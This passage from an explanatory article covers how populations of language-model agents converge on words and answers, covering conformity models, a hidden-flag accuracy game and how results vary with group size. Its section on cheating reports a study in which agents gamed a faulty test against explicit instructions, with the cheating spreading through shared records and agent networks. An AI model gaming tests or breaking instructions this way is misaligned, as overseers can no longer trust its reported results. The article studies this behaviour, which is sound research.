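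where N is the number of agents, h is the strength of the bias and α is how far listeners move. With 24 agents, one word per message, h = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the favored word wins 62% of the time. With ten words per message, it wins 99% of the time. Making the group ten times as large would have the same effect, because both changes reduce the role of luck.

Experiments with real models support parts of this. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents settled on different words from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose the same one. Longer messages reduced random early movement by about the predicted amount, but that test didn't measure which word the agents settled on.

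If the theory is right, more bandwidth helps a large population act on a weak shared leaning, whether or not it is sound. Hemmatian and colleagues are fairly optimistic about questions of fact. They report that networks of language models tend to converge on accurate answers because the models already lean towards them. But where the models share a mistake, the same process would make the population reliably wrong. Tanaka warns that agreement alone is not evidence that agents have reasoned together.

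When each agent sees everyone's opinion, the starting point can matter more than the leaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the current opinions of all the others, typically 49, and asked which of two positions they supported. An agent's chance of choosing the first position followed the formula

½ (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

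Here m runs from −1, when everyone holds the second position, to 1, when everyone holds the first. β measures conformity, and h measures the agent's own bias. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent picks the first position 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 4% of the time when all the others hold the second. A population that starts out on the second position can therefore stay there, even though every member is biased toward the first.

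### A hidden flag and up to 128 agents

The Flag Game has a right answer, which is the country whose flag is hidden. Pavlova and Tanaka, who work at a laboratory run by NTT Research and Harvard, hid one of 28 national flags and showed each agent a random piece covering a sixteenth of it. Some pieces identified the country, some suggested another country with a similar flag, and others fit many countries. The computer repeatedly picked a speaker and a listener. The speaker sent its guess with a one-sentence reason, and the listener kept the last eight messages it had received.

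With GPT-4o agents, the average share of agents that ended up naming the right country was highest in groups of 16 and lower in the largest groups. The table shows how the runs ended, with ranges based on stricter and looser definitions of agreement. In the remaining runs, the agents' answers were split among several countries.

| Number of agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split between rival answers |
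|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

Each row covers only about 40 runs, so the fall in correct agreement from about 50% to 40% could be chance. The change in how groups failed is much clearer. Small groups often agreed on a wrong country, while large ones split. Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that a split can be safer than agreeing on a wrong answer, because some agents still hold the right answer and could correct the others.

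Their explanation is based on what the agents can see. In one version of their mathematical model, 29% of pieces convince an agent of the true country and 16% convince it of the rival. A group of four has a 50% chance of including nobody with the second kind of piece and a 25% chance of including nobody with the first, so it can easily settle on a wrong answer. In a group of 16, these chances fall to 6% and 0.4%. Large groups therefore nearly always contain some agents who are sure of the truth and others who are sure of the rival, and both keep persuading the undecided.

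This explains the splits but not the peak. Pavlova and Tanaka acknowledge that the model produces a peak in average accuracy only when they allow for differences in the evidence between runs, and then the peak comes at 32 agents.

The communication design probably matters too. Each agent remembers eight messages, which could come from more than half of the other agents in a group of 16, but from at most 6% of them in a group of 128. The larger group has more evidence, but each agent hears a smaller part of it. A public list of guesses, or a manager who reads every report, might remove or shift the peak, but the researchers tried these designs with only eight agents. In NTT Research's own summary, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw also says that the figure of 16 is specific to the task, the model and the communication design.

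Extra agents also add less in other settings than in this game, where each one brings a new piece of the flag. In experiments on writing scientific proposals, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that adding agents did not guarantee more varied ideas. Having agents write before reading one another's work, or dividing them into subgroups, kept the ideas more varied with little loss of quality.

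### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents and six leading models, recording each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were forbidden to get around the test and told to report any problem they couldn't solve.

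When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
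| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect, so a single message could cause most of the harm. GPT-5.6-luna's high starting rate of cheating probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat being accepted.

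Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one agent planted to cheat in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid didn't assign the cheating neighbors at random, apart from the planted ones, but the experiments with controlled records also support the conclusion that cheating spreads. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

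Every agent in these networks had six neighbors, and Vaid varied only whether those neighbors were linked to one another, so the study can't show whether more links spread cheating faster. Cheating reached 26% of agents when the neighbors were linked and 34% when they mostly weren't, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

Agents with more links would be more likely to see cheating. If 5% of agents cheat and are scattered at random, an agent with six neighbors has a 26% chance of seeing at least one cheater, and an agent with twenty has a 64% chance. But agents with more links would also see more warnings. In small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 when two did. Warnings had to come early. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record already showed the cheat as accepted,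 compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

### Which studies test bandwidth

The table separates the number of agents from the two kinds of bandwidth.

| Study | Number of agents | Links | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues | Varied from 2 to about 10,000 | Anyone could meet anyone | Same number per agent |
| Passaro and colleagues | Constant in each comparison | Varied from four partners to everyone | Same average number per agent |
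| He and colleagues | 16 | Three each, with different path lengths | Results from three neighbors |
| Tanaka | Varied | Anyone could meet anyone | Length varied separately |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 50 in the main runs | Everyone saw everyone | 49 opinions at a time |
| Pavlova and Tanaka | Varied from 4 to 128 | Anyone could meet anyone | Same length, last eight remembered |
| Vaid's networks | 256 | Six each, in two arrangements | Work of six neighbors, with or without warnings |

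Flint and colleagues' results and the peak at 16 agents are therefore mainly about group size. Passaro and colleagues varied only the number of links, and Tanaka varied only the length of messages, but both used games without a right answer. The Flag Game could fill this gap because its agents can send a country with or without a reason. In the comparison of group sizes, they always sent a reason. Repeating the comparison with 128 agents that send only the country would show whether reasons help a large group resolve its split or help each side keep its supporters.
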